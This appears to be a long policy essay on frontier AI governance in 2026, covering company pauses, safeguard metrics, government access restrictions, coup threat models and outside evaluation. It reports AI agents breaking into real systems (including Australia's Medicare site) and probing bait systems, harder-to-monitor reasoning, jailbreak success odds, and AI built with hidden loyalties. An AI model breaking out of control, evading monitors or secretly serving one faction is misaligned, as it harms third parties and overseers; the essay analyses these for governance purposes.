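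The argument against the change is that a company most needs a commitment when it faces competition. A company can always find a rival that might overtake it, so a promise to stop only if others do may never take effect. The pause also protects people from accidents at that company, whatever its rivals do. For example, if its agents are likely to break into other companies' systems, stopping them is useful even if another developer's agents are just as dangerous.

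OpenAI slowed down in August, but Anthropic said it did not need to, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Axios reported that Anthropic had also said, after OpenAI disclosed the July attack, that it had found evidence of its own models breaching real systems during tests. Anthropic may have had good reasons to think its controls were adequate, but because it had not committed in advance to pausing, it was freer to judge them for itself after the problem appeared.

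A company can slow down when its own tests go badly, as OpenAI did in 2026, but it can also withdraw a promise to do so, as Anthropic did. Neither company was under an outside obligation strong enough to make restraint dependable.

### Measuring the two speeds

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, *The Epoch Brief* put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, five points above the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra. The two models came out 67 days apart, and the trend would have added about 2.6 points in that time.

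OpenAI's pauses were short by comparison. Even if the company had made no progress during the 25 days they lasted, it would have missed only about one point of improvement at the trend rate. The pauses gave engineers time to fix particular weaknesses but probably had little effect on the pace of AI development.

No comparable index exists for safeguards. Several measures improved over the same period, while one important measure got worse.

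| What testers or developers measured | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks | 59% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 91.5% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Tests in which a model went after bait systems | 56% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | None (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Time OpenAI took to notice an agent's escape or break-in | Eight days (July) | 15 minutes or less (September) |
| Time AISI's experts needed to defeat a leading system's biology safeguards | 10 minutes | More than seven hours |
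| How easily OpenAI could monitor the model's reasoning | Easier (earlier models) | Harder (GPT-6 Astra) |

The table doesn't show that safeguards are improving faster than the models, even though some of the safeguard figures improved more than the Epoch index did. The index compares many companies' models on a common scale, while most of the safeguard figures come from one company's own tests. The safeguard figures also concern different dangers, so they can't be added together.

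A model that solves 90 per cent of difficult problems is extremely useful, but a safeguard that stops 90 per cent of attacks may fail against anyone who tries several times. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting past Astra's refusals, an attacker would have a 59 per cent chance of at least one success in ten attempts. With GPT-5.6 Sol, he would have a 65 per cent chance in two attempts. Astra's stronger refusals would slow him down and give OpenAI more chances to catch him, but they would not stop him on their own.

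The bait test has a similar limit. If a model behaves well in all of *n* independent tests, its true rate of bad behaviour could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. After 1,000 clean tests, that upper limit would be about 0.3 per cent, equivalent to three or four agents in a group the size of July's 1,200. A model might also learn to recognise the bait without becoming more trustworthy elsewhere.

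Safeguards need to improve more as the possible damage grows. A simple estimate of the expected harm from misuse is

*H* = *n* × *q* × *s*

where *n* is the number of attempts, *q* the share that get past the safeguards and *s* the average damage when one does. The rise in Astra's refusal rate cut *q* from 41 to 8.5 per cent in OpenAI's tests, nearly a fivefold reduction. If a more capable model made each successful attack five times as damaging, that would cancel the whole improvement. Nobody has a reliable measure of *s* for models like Astra, so a better refusal rate does not establish that the total danger has fallen.

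Controls also take resources from a company's other work. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it covers. At that rate, a company that monitored everything could run only about 83 per cent as much AI work as a company with the same computing budget that monitored nothing. Anthropic has made its classifiers much cheaper, which suggests that such costs can fall, but until they do, competition will reward companies that monitor less.

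### What if capability jumps?

Safety frameworks work best when capability rises gradually. The company can then set a warning level somewhat below the dangerous one and prepare safeguards while the model is still in between. The gap between the two levels has to be at least

*r* × (*T* + *L*) + *J*

where *r* is the usual rate of progress, *T* the time between tests, *L* the time needed to prepare safeguards and *J* the largest sudden jump that might occur.

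The Epoch index can illustrate this, though it doesn't measure danger directly. If scores rose steadily by 14 points a year, a company that tested every four weeks and needed four weeks to prepare safeguards would need a gap of about 2.2 points between the score that triggers preparation and the dangerous level. Testing every week would reduce the gap to about 1.3 points. But if a new training method suddenly added three points, neither gap would be wide enough for the safeguards to be ready in time.

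More frequent testing would still help, because the company would discover the jump within a week instead of a month, and the model would spend less time without proper safeguards. But frequent tests cost money and take up experts' time, and they can miss a danger they were not designed to measure. A test on which a model already scores 100 per cent, as Astra did on ExploitBench, cannot detect further improvement.

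A better response is to apply strong safeguards before a model reaches the threshold. Since August, OpenAI has required that any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it rated only High, be covered by its new monitoring during all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools. This protects the company even if it misjudges when a model will become Critical. However, it also burdens the development of models that turn out not to need the protection, and the monitoring can become less effective as models improve, as happened with Astra.

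### Calls for a slower pace

By September, some of the people developing frontier models said safety should determine the speed of progress. Pachocki wrote that the rapid rise of machine intelligence called for "extreme caution". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected progress on alignment and safety to set the company's pace "from here on", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren*. He also said that it had "all gone quite well" so far and that companies had better tools to meet the growing challenge.

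Warnings from former researchers and resignations by employees also put pressure on OpenAI, and *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) linked them to the company's more cautious stance. At a staff meeting, Altman had raised the possibility of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories. OpenAI was also short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company short of computing power gives up less by pausing a training run if it can use some of the same computers to serve customers.

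OpenAI's policy proposals changed as well. In November 2025, it argued that most uses of AI at about the existing level of capability needed little additional regulation, though the whole field might have to slow down as systems approached the ability to improve themselves. Ten months later, OpenAI's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements for the few companies at the frontier and international standards for when development should slow or stop.

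If enough developers joined, a joint pause would avoid much of the competitive disadvantage that makes companies reluctant to stop alone. Chinese models trail American ones by a few months, so if American companies paused for longer than that while Chinese developers continued at full speed, the Chinese developers could take the lead. The gap might close more slowly if Chinese developers depend on copying American models and research, because American companies would be producing less for them to copy.

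Companies would also need a way to check that their rivals had stopped training. On 29 September, technology executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House that includes outside assessment and oversight by a committee of each company's board. But Vellante (2026) points out in *The AI control gap* that the accord creates no public authority with mandatory access to the companies or the power to penalise them. If one company suspected another of secretly continuing to train, it might have no way to find out and a strong incentive to resume its own training.

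## Who decides who gets access, and what power does that give them?

Until the spring of 2026, American companies largely decided who could use their frontier models. Then the White House asked Anthropic not to give Mythos to more customers, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, which cited the Wall Street Journal. Officials apparently feared that the wrong people would get access to the model's hacking abilities. They also worried that Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to serve both the government and more customers, a concern more about the government's own supply than about public safety.

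No law allowed the White House to block the expansion. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but that would have worsened its relationship with the administration. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to President Trump, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

### The order of 2 June

Trump set out a more formal process on 2 June in an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Federal agencies had 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose which partners would get access next.

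Press reports described the order as giving the government up to 30 days to review a model before public release. The order's wording places that period before release to "other trusted partners", so the government could have a model for a month, and approved partners could have it for several more weeks, before the public gets it. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

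The order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models. But *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) warns that companies that decline to take part may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners. So a company that sells to the government is less free to refuse than the word "voluntary" suggests. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a hospital left off the list of partners could not use it to challenge the decision.

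None of this was ready when the government next intervened. At the start of August, as the 60 days ran out, Axios reported that the administration was close to issuing the framework but had not yet done so.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, it received a directive to keep all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not check nationality in time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known US use of export control powers of this kind.

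The letter gave no specific reasons, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, but they had given the company only verbal evidence. The jailbreak, which Amazon's researchers had found, was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws.

Officials had been uneasy about such models since April. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of technology advisers, said on a podcast that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Sacks blamed Amodei for alarming people but accepted that there was "some truth" in the warning. If officials believed that anyone could unlock such a weapon with a simple request, a sudden order was understandable.

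But a ban based on nationality does little about a jailbreak, which was apparently the danger the government had identified. The technique would have worked equally well for an American criminal, who could still use the model under the directive. The directive also excluded any foreign engineer at Anthropic who might have helped to fix the problem. US export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, which may explain why the government had this power.

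Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief now at the AI security company Corridor, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those already posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. According to Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, he said that almost no one working in cybersecurity saw "any factual basis" for what the government had done, and that if the administration wanted to beat China, the directive was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do".

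Anthropic's tests support Stamos on the technique, since weaker models could find the same flaws. They don't settle whether a brief halt was reasonable before anyone had run those tests. A suspension is easy to reverse, so caution could justify a few days' halt while experts checked the evidence. That argument is much weaker after a week or two, especially when the government has published nothing that outsiders can check.

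On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, returned worldwide the next day. The version with fewer safeguards may have returned first because officials cared mainly about who the users were. They could approve a short list of defenders but not hundreds of millions of customers.

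By then, besides training its new classifier, Anthropic had promised to give officials earlier access to models and safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and set aside computing power for government testing. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce". Much of this was cooperation of a kind the June order had described as voluntary, but Anthropic agreed to it while one of its main products was off the market. Anthropic said the commitments built on earlier work with the government, so the directive may mainly have changed how far that cooperation went.

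### About twenty approved customers

OpenAI avoided a similar order by limiting its release in advance. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company had shown officials the model and its launch plans, and that they asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI did so on 26 June, a few hours before Anthropic announced the return of Mythos 5. OpenAI had concluded that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks, and that it fell below the Critical level in the company's framework.

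Accounts differ on who picked the partners. OpenAI said it had shared their participation with the government, which could mean that it chose them and passed on the names. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that only about 20 customers, all approved by the administration, could use Sol. OpenAI did not name them, so a security company that was left out could not find out whether its main competitor had access.

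OpenAI complied but objected to the process. It did not want government control of access to become "the long-term default", because this would keep the best tools from businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It accepted a short delay as the surest route to a wide release. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who had co-written a bill to regulate AI, said officials were making the decisions with no law, process or oversight.

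The wide release began on 9 July, after the administration approved it. Quartz (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, had evaluated Sol and that OpenAI had sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with the Commerce and Treasury secretaries and the National Cyber Director.

This was a better process than the one Anthropic went through. Experts tested the model, the company could respond to their concerns, and the delay lasted only 13 days. But Altman confirmed that he was still discussing a possible government equity stake with the administration. A government that owns part of one developer has a financial reason to approve that developer's models and delay its rivals' releases. Nobody has shown that the possible stake influenced the decision on Sol, but a published standard would make this easier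 to check.

### What the September order and commitments enforce

On 29 September, Trump signed an order renaming artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence" in federal usage. His science adviser got 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). The order neither grants nor restricts access to any model, but the definition could matter later if Congress uses it to decide which systems need a review. If it is as broad as the present definition, it would cover both spelling checkers and Mythos.

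On the same day, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, formally the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company would adopt "robust internal controls" and that its outside auditor would report on them to a committee of its board. The controls include monitoring a model's capabilities and alignment, as well as giving staff the authority to prevent break-ins, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball).

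These are useful steps. An auditor who reports directly to the board can tell it things that managers would rather leave out. But Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, points out that no public authority receives the reports. If an auditor finds that a company's monitoring has failed, the board can order repairs or do nothing, and outsiders may never learn which it chose.

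Trump called the commitment "morally binding" and suggested a committee of about ten people to oversee the industry, without defining its powers. House Speaker Mike Johnson mentioned "consequences" for companies that broke the agreement but did not describe any. Trump listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. Duball noticed that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against companies that deceive their customers and would be a natural place to complain if a developer lied about its controls.

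Some supporters of the joint commitment think it is incomplete. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), published by the Cato Institute, which favours limited government, welcomes it as a path towards self-regulation but says other questions about governing frontier AI remain open. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a start", and the commitment itself says it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wants legal liability and regulation instead.

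The commitment also does little to settle who gets access. Its known provisions concern how companies control their models, so each company can still choose its customers, and the government can still pressure it to choose differently. Researchers who can't get access to Mythos have no more right to an explanation than before.

### Users and governments outside the United States

The June directive made no distinction between allies and adversaries, and both lost access on the same evening. Fable 5 came back for American and foreign customers on 1 July, but Mythos 5 returned only to American organisations. The Glasswing programme's partners abroad had to wait while Anthropic negotiated with Washington, and they were still waiting in September.

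Foreign users benefit from American access when they use the same software. If a partner in Texas finds a flaw in a widely used browser and the developer repairs it, a hospital in Portugal can install the same update. But American partners are unlikely to examine the hospital's own booking system or a program that only Portuguese hospitals use. To check those, the hospital's security staff would need access to the model themselves, or someone they trusted would have to run it for them.

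Foreign customers also have to consider whether they can depend on a hosted American model. A company that built its defences around Fable 5 in June lost access after three days because of a foreign government's decision. An open-weight model may be less capable, but nobody can withdraw it from a company that has already downloaded it. Export restrictions on hosted models can therefore push foreign customers towards the Chinese systems that many American officials want them to avoid.

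Governments abroad have a harder problem, because they may need to understand a model that no one in their country is allowed to use. The United Kingdom is better placed than most because its AI institute, AISI, helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, although it works with developers on a voluntary basis. The European Union's AI Act is binding, and it presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. But Bello notes that this threshold measures computing power instead of what the model can do, and that the accompanying code lets each company define its own risk tiers. The Act also applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market, so the EU has little control over a model that stays inside an American laboratory.

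A model kept inside the laboratory can still affect people outside it. In June, one of OpenAI's agents broke into the website of Medicare, Australia's public health system, as Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later disclosed. According to Görgen, OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Australian officials had no say in how OpenAI ran its agents, and for about a month they knew less than OpenAI did about a break-in to their own system.

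Some countries want a shared institution to fill this gap. Finland and Norway have proposed one that could call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold, and signatories from 29 countries and the European Commission have backed the idea. Bello objects that states can't respond to a company crossing a threshold if they haven't defined the threshold together and don't know the company has crossed it. The institution would need access to unreleased models, or at least to trustworthy test results, and most of the relevant companies are American. In late September, the United States and China agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents. The channel might help after something goes wrong, but it doesn't give other countries any insight into either side's models.

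### How exclusive access could help a small group seize power

Being left out of a restricted release is usually a commercial or security problem, but with much more capable AI it could become a political one. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a country, including an established democracy.

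Coups usually need many people because soldiers have to follow orders, civil servants have to run the government, and other workers have to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, and a ruler who loses enough of them loses power. If AI systems could do this work and obeyed only one person, that person could rule without anyone else's consent.

Exclusive access is one of three risks that Davidson and colleagues identify. It could lead to a coup in four steps:

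1. A company or government develops AI that is better than top human experts at the skills needed to gain power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking.
2. A few senior people in the project or the government get access to these abilities, while everyone else has weaker systems.
3. They use the AI to increase their power. They might, for instance, learn their opponents' secrets or win political contests that they would otherwise have lost.
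4. They become strong enough to stage a coup, and the people who might have stopped them have nothing comparable to use in response.

The other two risks would make the last step easier. In one, leaders replace staff and soldiers with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. In the other, someone builds AI that appears to serve the public but secretly serves that person. A chief executive could order the company's AI workforce to give the next generation of models a hidden loyalty, and those models would then help design later ones. The hidden loyalty could spread to systems that an army or government had bought in good faith.

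Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to set and enforce rules against such misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties, and share frontier systems with several stakeholders. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of advanced AI, supervise frontier projects more closely, and buy the AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier. If one supplier's models had a secret loyalty, an army that used several suppliers would still have systems without it.

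The restricted releases of 2026 are very different from this scenario. Mythos went to dozens of organisations, some of which compete with each other. Models that are good at hacking also cannot replace an army, and a coup would need control of physical things such as weapons and buildings. A company that keeps its best model for internal use comes closer to the second step, because no outside customer has the model. Giving several independent organisations access to it would reduce the danger, even if the public still had to wait.

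But each organisation that gets access could leak the capability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each holder of a powerful model has an 80 per cent chance of noticing and resisting an attempt to misuse it to gain power, and a 2 per cent chance of letting it reach criminals. If the holders act independently, the two dangers change with the number of holders as follows.

| Holders of the model | Chance that nobody resists a power grab | Chance of at least one leak |
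|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 6% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10% |
| 50 | Almost zero | 64% |

In the example, moving from one holder to three removes most of the danger of a power grab, while moving from five to 50 mainly adds a risk of leaks. The best number depends on which danger is worse, but the example gives a reason to think a few holders could be better than one or everyone. This depends heavily on the holders being independent. Five companies that all need the same government's approval to keep the model might all stay silent when that government misuses it. Holders also need enough information and computing power to recognise a power grab, and access to a model does not guarantee either.

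### Spreading access or restricting it

Zuckerberg and Amodei gave opposing answers in July 2026, when several AI executives published proposals within two weeks. On 27 July, Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and for tighter controls on the chips and copying techniques that help China develop strong open-weight models, but not for a blanket ban on such models. According to Axios, he feared that dangerous capabilities would spread faster than anyone could contain them. A day later, Zuckerberg argued that making "personal superintelligence" widely available would help prevent a handful of companies and governments from controlling AI.

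Zuckerberg's argument works well against a gatekeeper who wants to keep people ignorant or dependent. A journalist with a strong model can examine thousands of government documents, and a small company can check its software without asking permission. If many people have similar AI, a group that misuses its own will face more capable opponents, which is why, in Drexler's account, widely held supercapability gives nobody dominance.

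However, access to the same model does not give people equal power. A person might run one agent while a company runs 10,000, because the company can pay for the computing. And if people reach their personal superintelligence through Meta's computers, Meta can change or withdraw it. Meta would lose that control only if it released the model's weights, which would also make the model available to criminals.

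Wide access does not necessarily help attackers and defenders equally. The imbalance is greatest in biology, where even a million well-intentioned people cannot undo the harm done by one person who releases a dangerous virus. Wide access is therefore a better check on political power than on terrorism, and it would be a mistake to apply the same access policy to every capability.

Amodei's position deals with that danger more directly. A required test could stop a company from releasing a model that gives strong help with weapons, even if the company was eager to sell it. But a test only measures what a model can do, so someone still has to choose who gets a model that fails, and Amodei's proposal creates a gatekeeper with more authority than the ones Zuckerberg already fears. Controls on chips and copying would also restrain Anthropic's competitors. Zuckerberg's company has interests too,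 since it has published the weights of many of its models and gains from rules that permit this.

The two men's arguments are strongest for different capabilities, which suggests restricting some and not others. Most of what a frontier model does, from translation to ordinary programming, should be widely available, because it gives an attacker little special help but would give a gatekeeper a lot of power if it were scarce. The case for restriction is strongest for a few abilities with which one person could kill very many people. Restricting only those would also limit the harm a bad gatekeeper could do.

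### Companies, governments and independent bodies

Whoever controls the restricted part needs enough expertise to recognise danger and must answer to someone for mistakes. Companies, governments and independent bodies have different weaknesses in both expertise and accountability.

| Gatekeeper | Expertise | Accountability | Room for abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Knows its models and sees how customers use them, but knows less about spies and organised crime | Answers to its board, its owners and the courts | Can favour large customers, refuse rivals or keep the best model for itself |
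| Government | Has secret intelligence and can run classified tests, but needs companies' technical help | Answers to voters, legislators and courts, provided that it acts under clear laws and gives reasons | Can punish critics, help allies or reserve capabilities for its own use |
| Independent body | Can compare models from different companies, but must recruit scarce experts | Depends on its legal charter and on who appoints and pays its leaders | Companies or a government may gain control of it |

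A company can change its own rules when they become inconvenient. Bello describes how Anthropic acknowledged in April that a new model met its threshold for chemical and biological weapons "under a very literal reading". Anthropic argued that the model did not pose the level of risk the threshold was meant to capture, and in May it rewrote the threshold. It may have been right about the risk, since early thresholds were guesses about models that did not exist yet. But Anthropic set the threshold, judged whether its own model had met it and then changed it, all without needing an outsider's agreement.

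A few people can control such a company. Under the structure described in Anthropic's filing to go public, which Fortune reported on in October 2026, ordinary shareholders have almost no say. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. On nearly everything else, a single share that the seven co-founders hold through a company of their own carries 50.1 per cent of the vote, enough to outvote all other shareholders combined.

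This arrangement has an advantage for safety. Investors could not force Anthropic to sell Mythos to everyone who could pay. The trustees would have less to gain from such sales than stockholders would, and the founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which they can do without losing their joint vote. Under the White House commitment, the auditors' reports would go to a committee of a board that the trust largely chooses.

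The structure that keeps investors from weakening the access rules would also protect a bad decision by the founders and trustees. Shareholders could not outvote them, and customers, excluded researchers and foreign governments have no vote. The public therefore depends on the judgement of a small group that it did not choose. The founders' control ends only when fewer than three of them have remained in their holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, although it can be amended.

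A government has a better claim to decide on the public's behalf, but in 2026 Anthropic had reason to fear how the government would use that power. The Winnipeg Free Press reported that the Pentagon had designated the company a national security risk after it raised ethical and safety concerns about the use of AI in war. Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Anthropic had sued. These events don't prove that the June directive was a punishment, and OpenAI, which had better relations with the administration, also faced limits two weeks later. But when a government has quarrelled with a company and acts against it without giving written reasons, it can't easily dispel the suspicion that it is punishing the company.

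Governments also change their own limits. In 2025, the US government revoked an order that had required developers to report models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Under the June order, the threshold for a covered frontier model may be secret, so the public could not tell whether an administration lowered it for one company or raised it for another. Secrecy keeps attackers from learning what the tests check for, but a court or a congressional committee could examine the threshold in private.

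An independent body could take some of these decisions away from both. On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one that industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. It would test models before release. These reviews would be voluntary at first but might later become binding rules on access to the most powerful systems. According to Görgen, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also been planning their own standards body, which they hope to launch by early 2027.

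Görgen distrusts that plan because the body would help define how companies report incidents, and OpenAI had just taken weeks to tell Australia about one. His concern also applies to Hassabis's version if companies can reduce the body's funding when they dislike its findings. A compulsory fee set by law would make the body harder to pressure. But the body would still hire many of its experts from the companies it tests, and some of them would hope to return.

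An independent standards body without legal authority would not have prevented the events of June. It could have compared Fable 5 with weaker models and published its findings, but the Commerce Department could have ignored them. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as it acts under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

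Such a law could still let the government suspend a model immediately in an emergency, but require it to give its evidence to the independent body within 72 hours or lift the suspension. Under that rule, the suspension that began on 12 June would have ended on 15 June unless officials had produced a better reason than the one Anthropic heard.

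## What would justify trust between developers and users?

Even if a law made officials justify a suspension, developers and users would still have to rely on each other for things they can't check. A hospital can't inspect how a model it uses was trained, and the developer can't see what an approved customer does with the answers. More trust between them would make people safer only if both sides were trustworthy.

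The philosopher Annette Baier separated trust from reliance in her 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust*. People who trust someone give that person the power to harm something they care about and count on the person's goodwill not to use it, whereas reliance needs no goodwill. Immanuel Kant's neighbours could rely on his regular habits to tell the time, and if he had slept late he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them. In Baier's terms, people mostly rely on a model and trust the company behind it. A wrong date from the model disappoints customers, but the company betrays them if it secretly makes the model's answers worse.

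Onora O'Neill, another philosopher, gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on trust in 2002. She has argued since then that "more trust" is a poor aim, because people who trust the untrustworthy get hurt. She thinks people should instead trust those who deserve it and refuse the rest, which takes evidence that someone is honest, competent and reliable. She also doubts that openness is enough, because an organisation can publish thousands of pages and still mislead its readers. In her view, deception damages trust more than secrecy does.

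Under tiered access, developers and users have to trust each other. When OpenAI gives a security engineer a model that writes exploits, the company and strangers whose computers she could attack become vulnerable to her. She is also vulnerable to OpenAI, because she builds her work around a service it can withdraw. But the company has identity checks, classifiers and the power to close her account, while she can only complain or go elsewhere.

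Before depending on the service, a user would want to know whether the model is reliable, whether the company discloses its restrictions, whether anyone will reconsider a refusal, and whether outsiders can check the company's safety claims.

### Models that guess

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, asks models factual questions in a test called AA-Omniscience and records what they do when they don't know the answer. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59 per cent of the questions it could not answer correctly. In late October, the rate was 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

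These rates matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to believe an answer. Suppose two models each know the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions. One guesses wrongly on 59 per cent of the other 400, so it gives 836 answers, of which 72 per cent are right. The other guesses wrongly on 4 per cent, so it gives 616 answers, of which 97 per cent are right, and is much safer to believe even though it knows no more than the first.

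Whether 97 per cent is good enough depends on the cost of a mistake. If a correct answer saves *b* and a wrong one costs *c*, it makes sense to accept answers unchecked only when the chance that they are right exceeds

*c* / (*b* + *c*)

For a lawyer who saves ten minutes when a citation is right and loses ten hours when it is wrong, that threshold is 98.4 per cent. She should check both models' citations. If a check takes three minutes, she still saves time with either model.

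The guessing rate has to be read alongside accuracy, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero but be useless. The test also covers only facts that a model recalls, and a programmer can check code better by running it than by relying on an average score. But Artificial Analysis needed only ordinary access to produce these figures, so reliability is one of the easier things for outsiders to verify.

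### Restrictions that users can't see

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it promised to tell users about every hand-over to Opus 4.8. The subjects Anthropic listed did not include the hidden restrictions on frontier AI development that Fortune reported. Anthropic could therefore keep its promise and still leave a machine-learning researcher with a false picture of the service.

Anthropic expected the restrictions to affect 0.03 per cent of all traffic, but most of that traffic would have come from people building AI models, so the restrictions could have affected a much larger share of their requests. If they sent 0.1 per cent of all requests, and all the affected requests were theirs, that share would have been 30 per cent.

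A company can keep a safeguard's exact threshold secret and still say what subject it covers, as Anthropic does in cybersecurity. Baier argued that trust is unsound if it would collapse once each side knew what the other was relying on. Hidden restrictions fail this test because they depend on users not knowing about them. Anthropic's later decision to make them visible therefore mattered to whether users' trust was sound.

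Companies also leave out information that has little to do with safeguards. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of a comparison of developers by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gives OpenAI zero for disclosing how it acquired the data for its o3 and o4-mini models. OpenAI had named three broad sources: public information, material from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers. That description fits many models, and a novelist could not use it to find out whether her books were in the data.

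### Getting a decision reconsidered

Anthropic lets people appeal against bans, but its published figures on appeals don't cover organisations that asked for Mythos and didn't get it. OpenAI's support staff can't explain why an identity check failed, so an honest applicant may never find out whether the problem was a blurred photograph, a technical fault or a judgement about her work.

An appeal to the company that made the decision can correct a mistake caused by a blurred photograph, but it helps much less when an applicant suspects the company rejected her because she works for a competitor. She would need a reviewer outside the company who could see the reasons without revealing them to her, and a deadline for an answer.

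O'Neill's example of a trustworthy business is a shop that takes back goods without an argument. The shop pays for its own mistakes, which gives customers a reason to trust the goods. A developer could do something similar by paying an outside reviewer to hear appeals and publishing how often the reviewer reversed its decisions. Some impostors would appeal too, so the reviewer would need security expertise, and reviews would be slow and expensive. They might be practical for the few thousand organisations that want the most restricted models, but not for millions of banned spam accounts.

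### METR inside Anthropic

Users can't check most safety claims themselves, because the evidence is inside the company. In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that each frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. The company's reason was that it wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish everything, since some of the information would help criminals or competitors.

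Six METR staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto publication. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal advice and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

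The first large result came on 5 November, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI had sped up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or three times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

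METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a plausible safety reason as well as a commercial one, because publishing ways to speed up AI research would accelerate the race between developers. But readers still have to trust METR for much of the argument. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact anything non-public, which is broader than the categories it described in October. Later reports should show whether the narrower terms make a difference.

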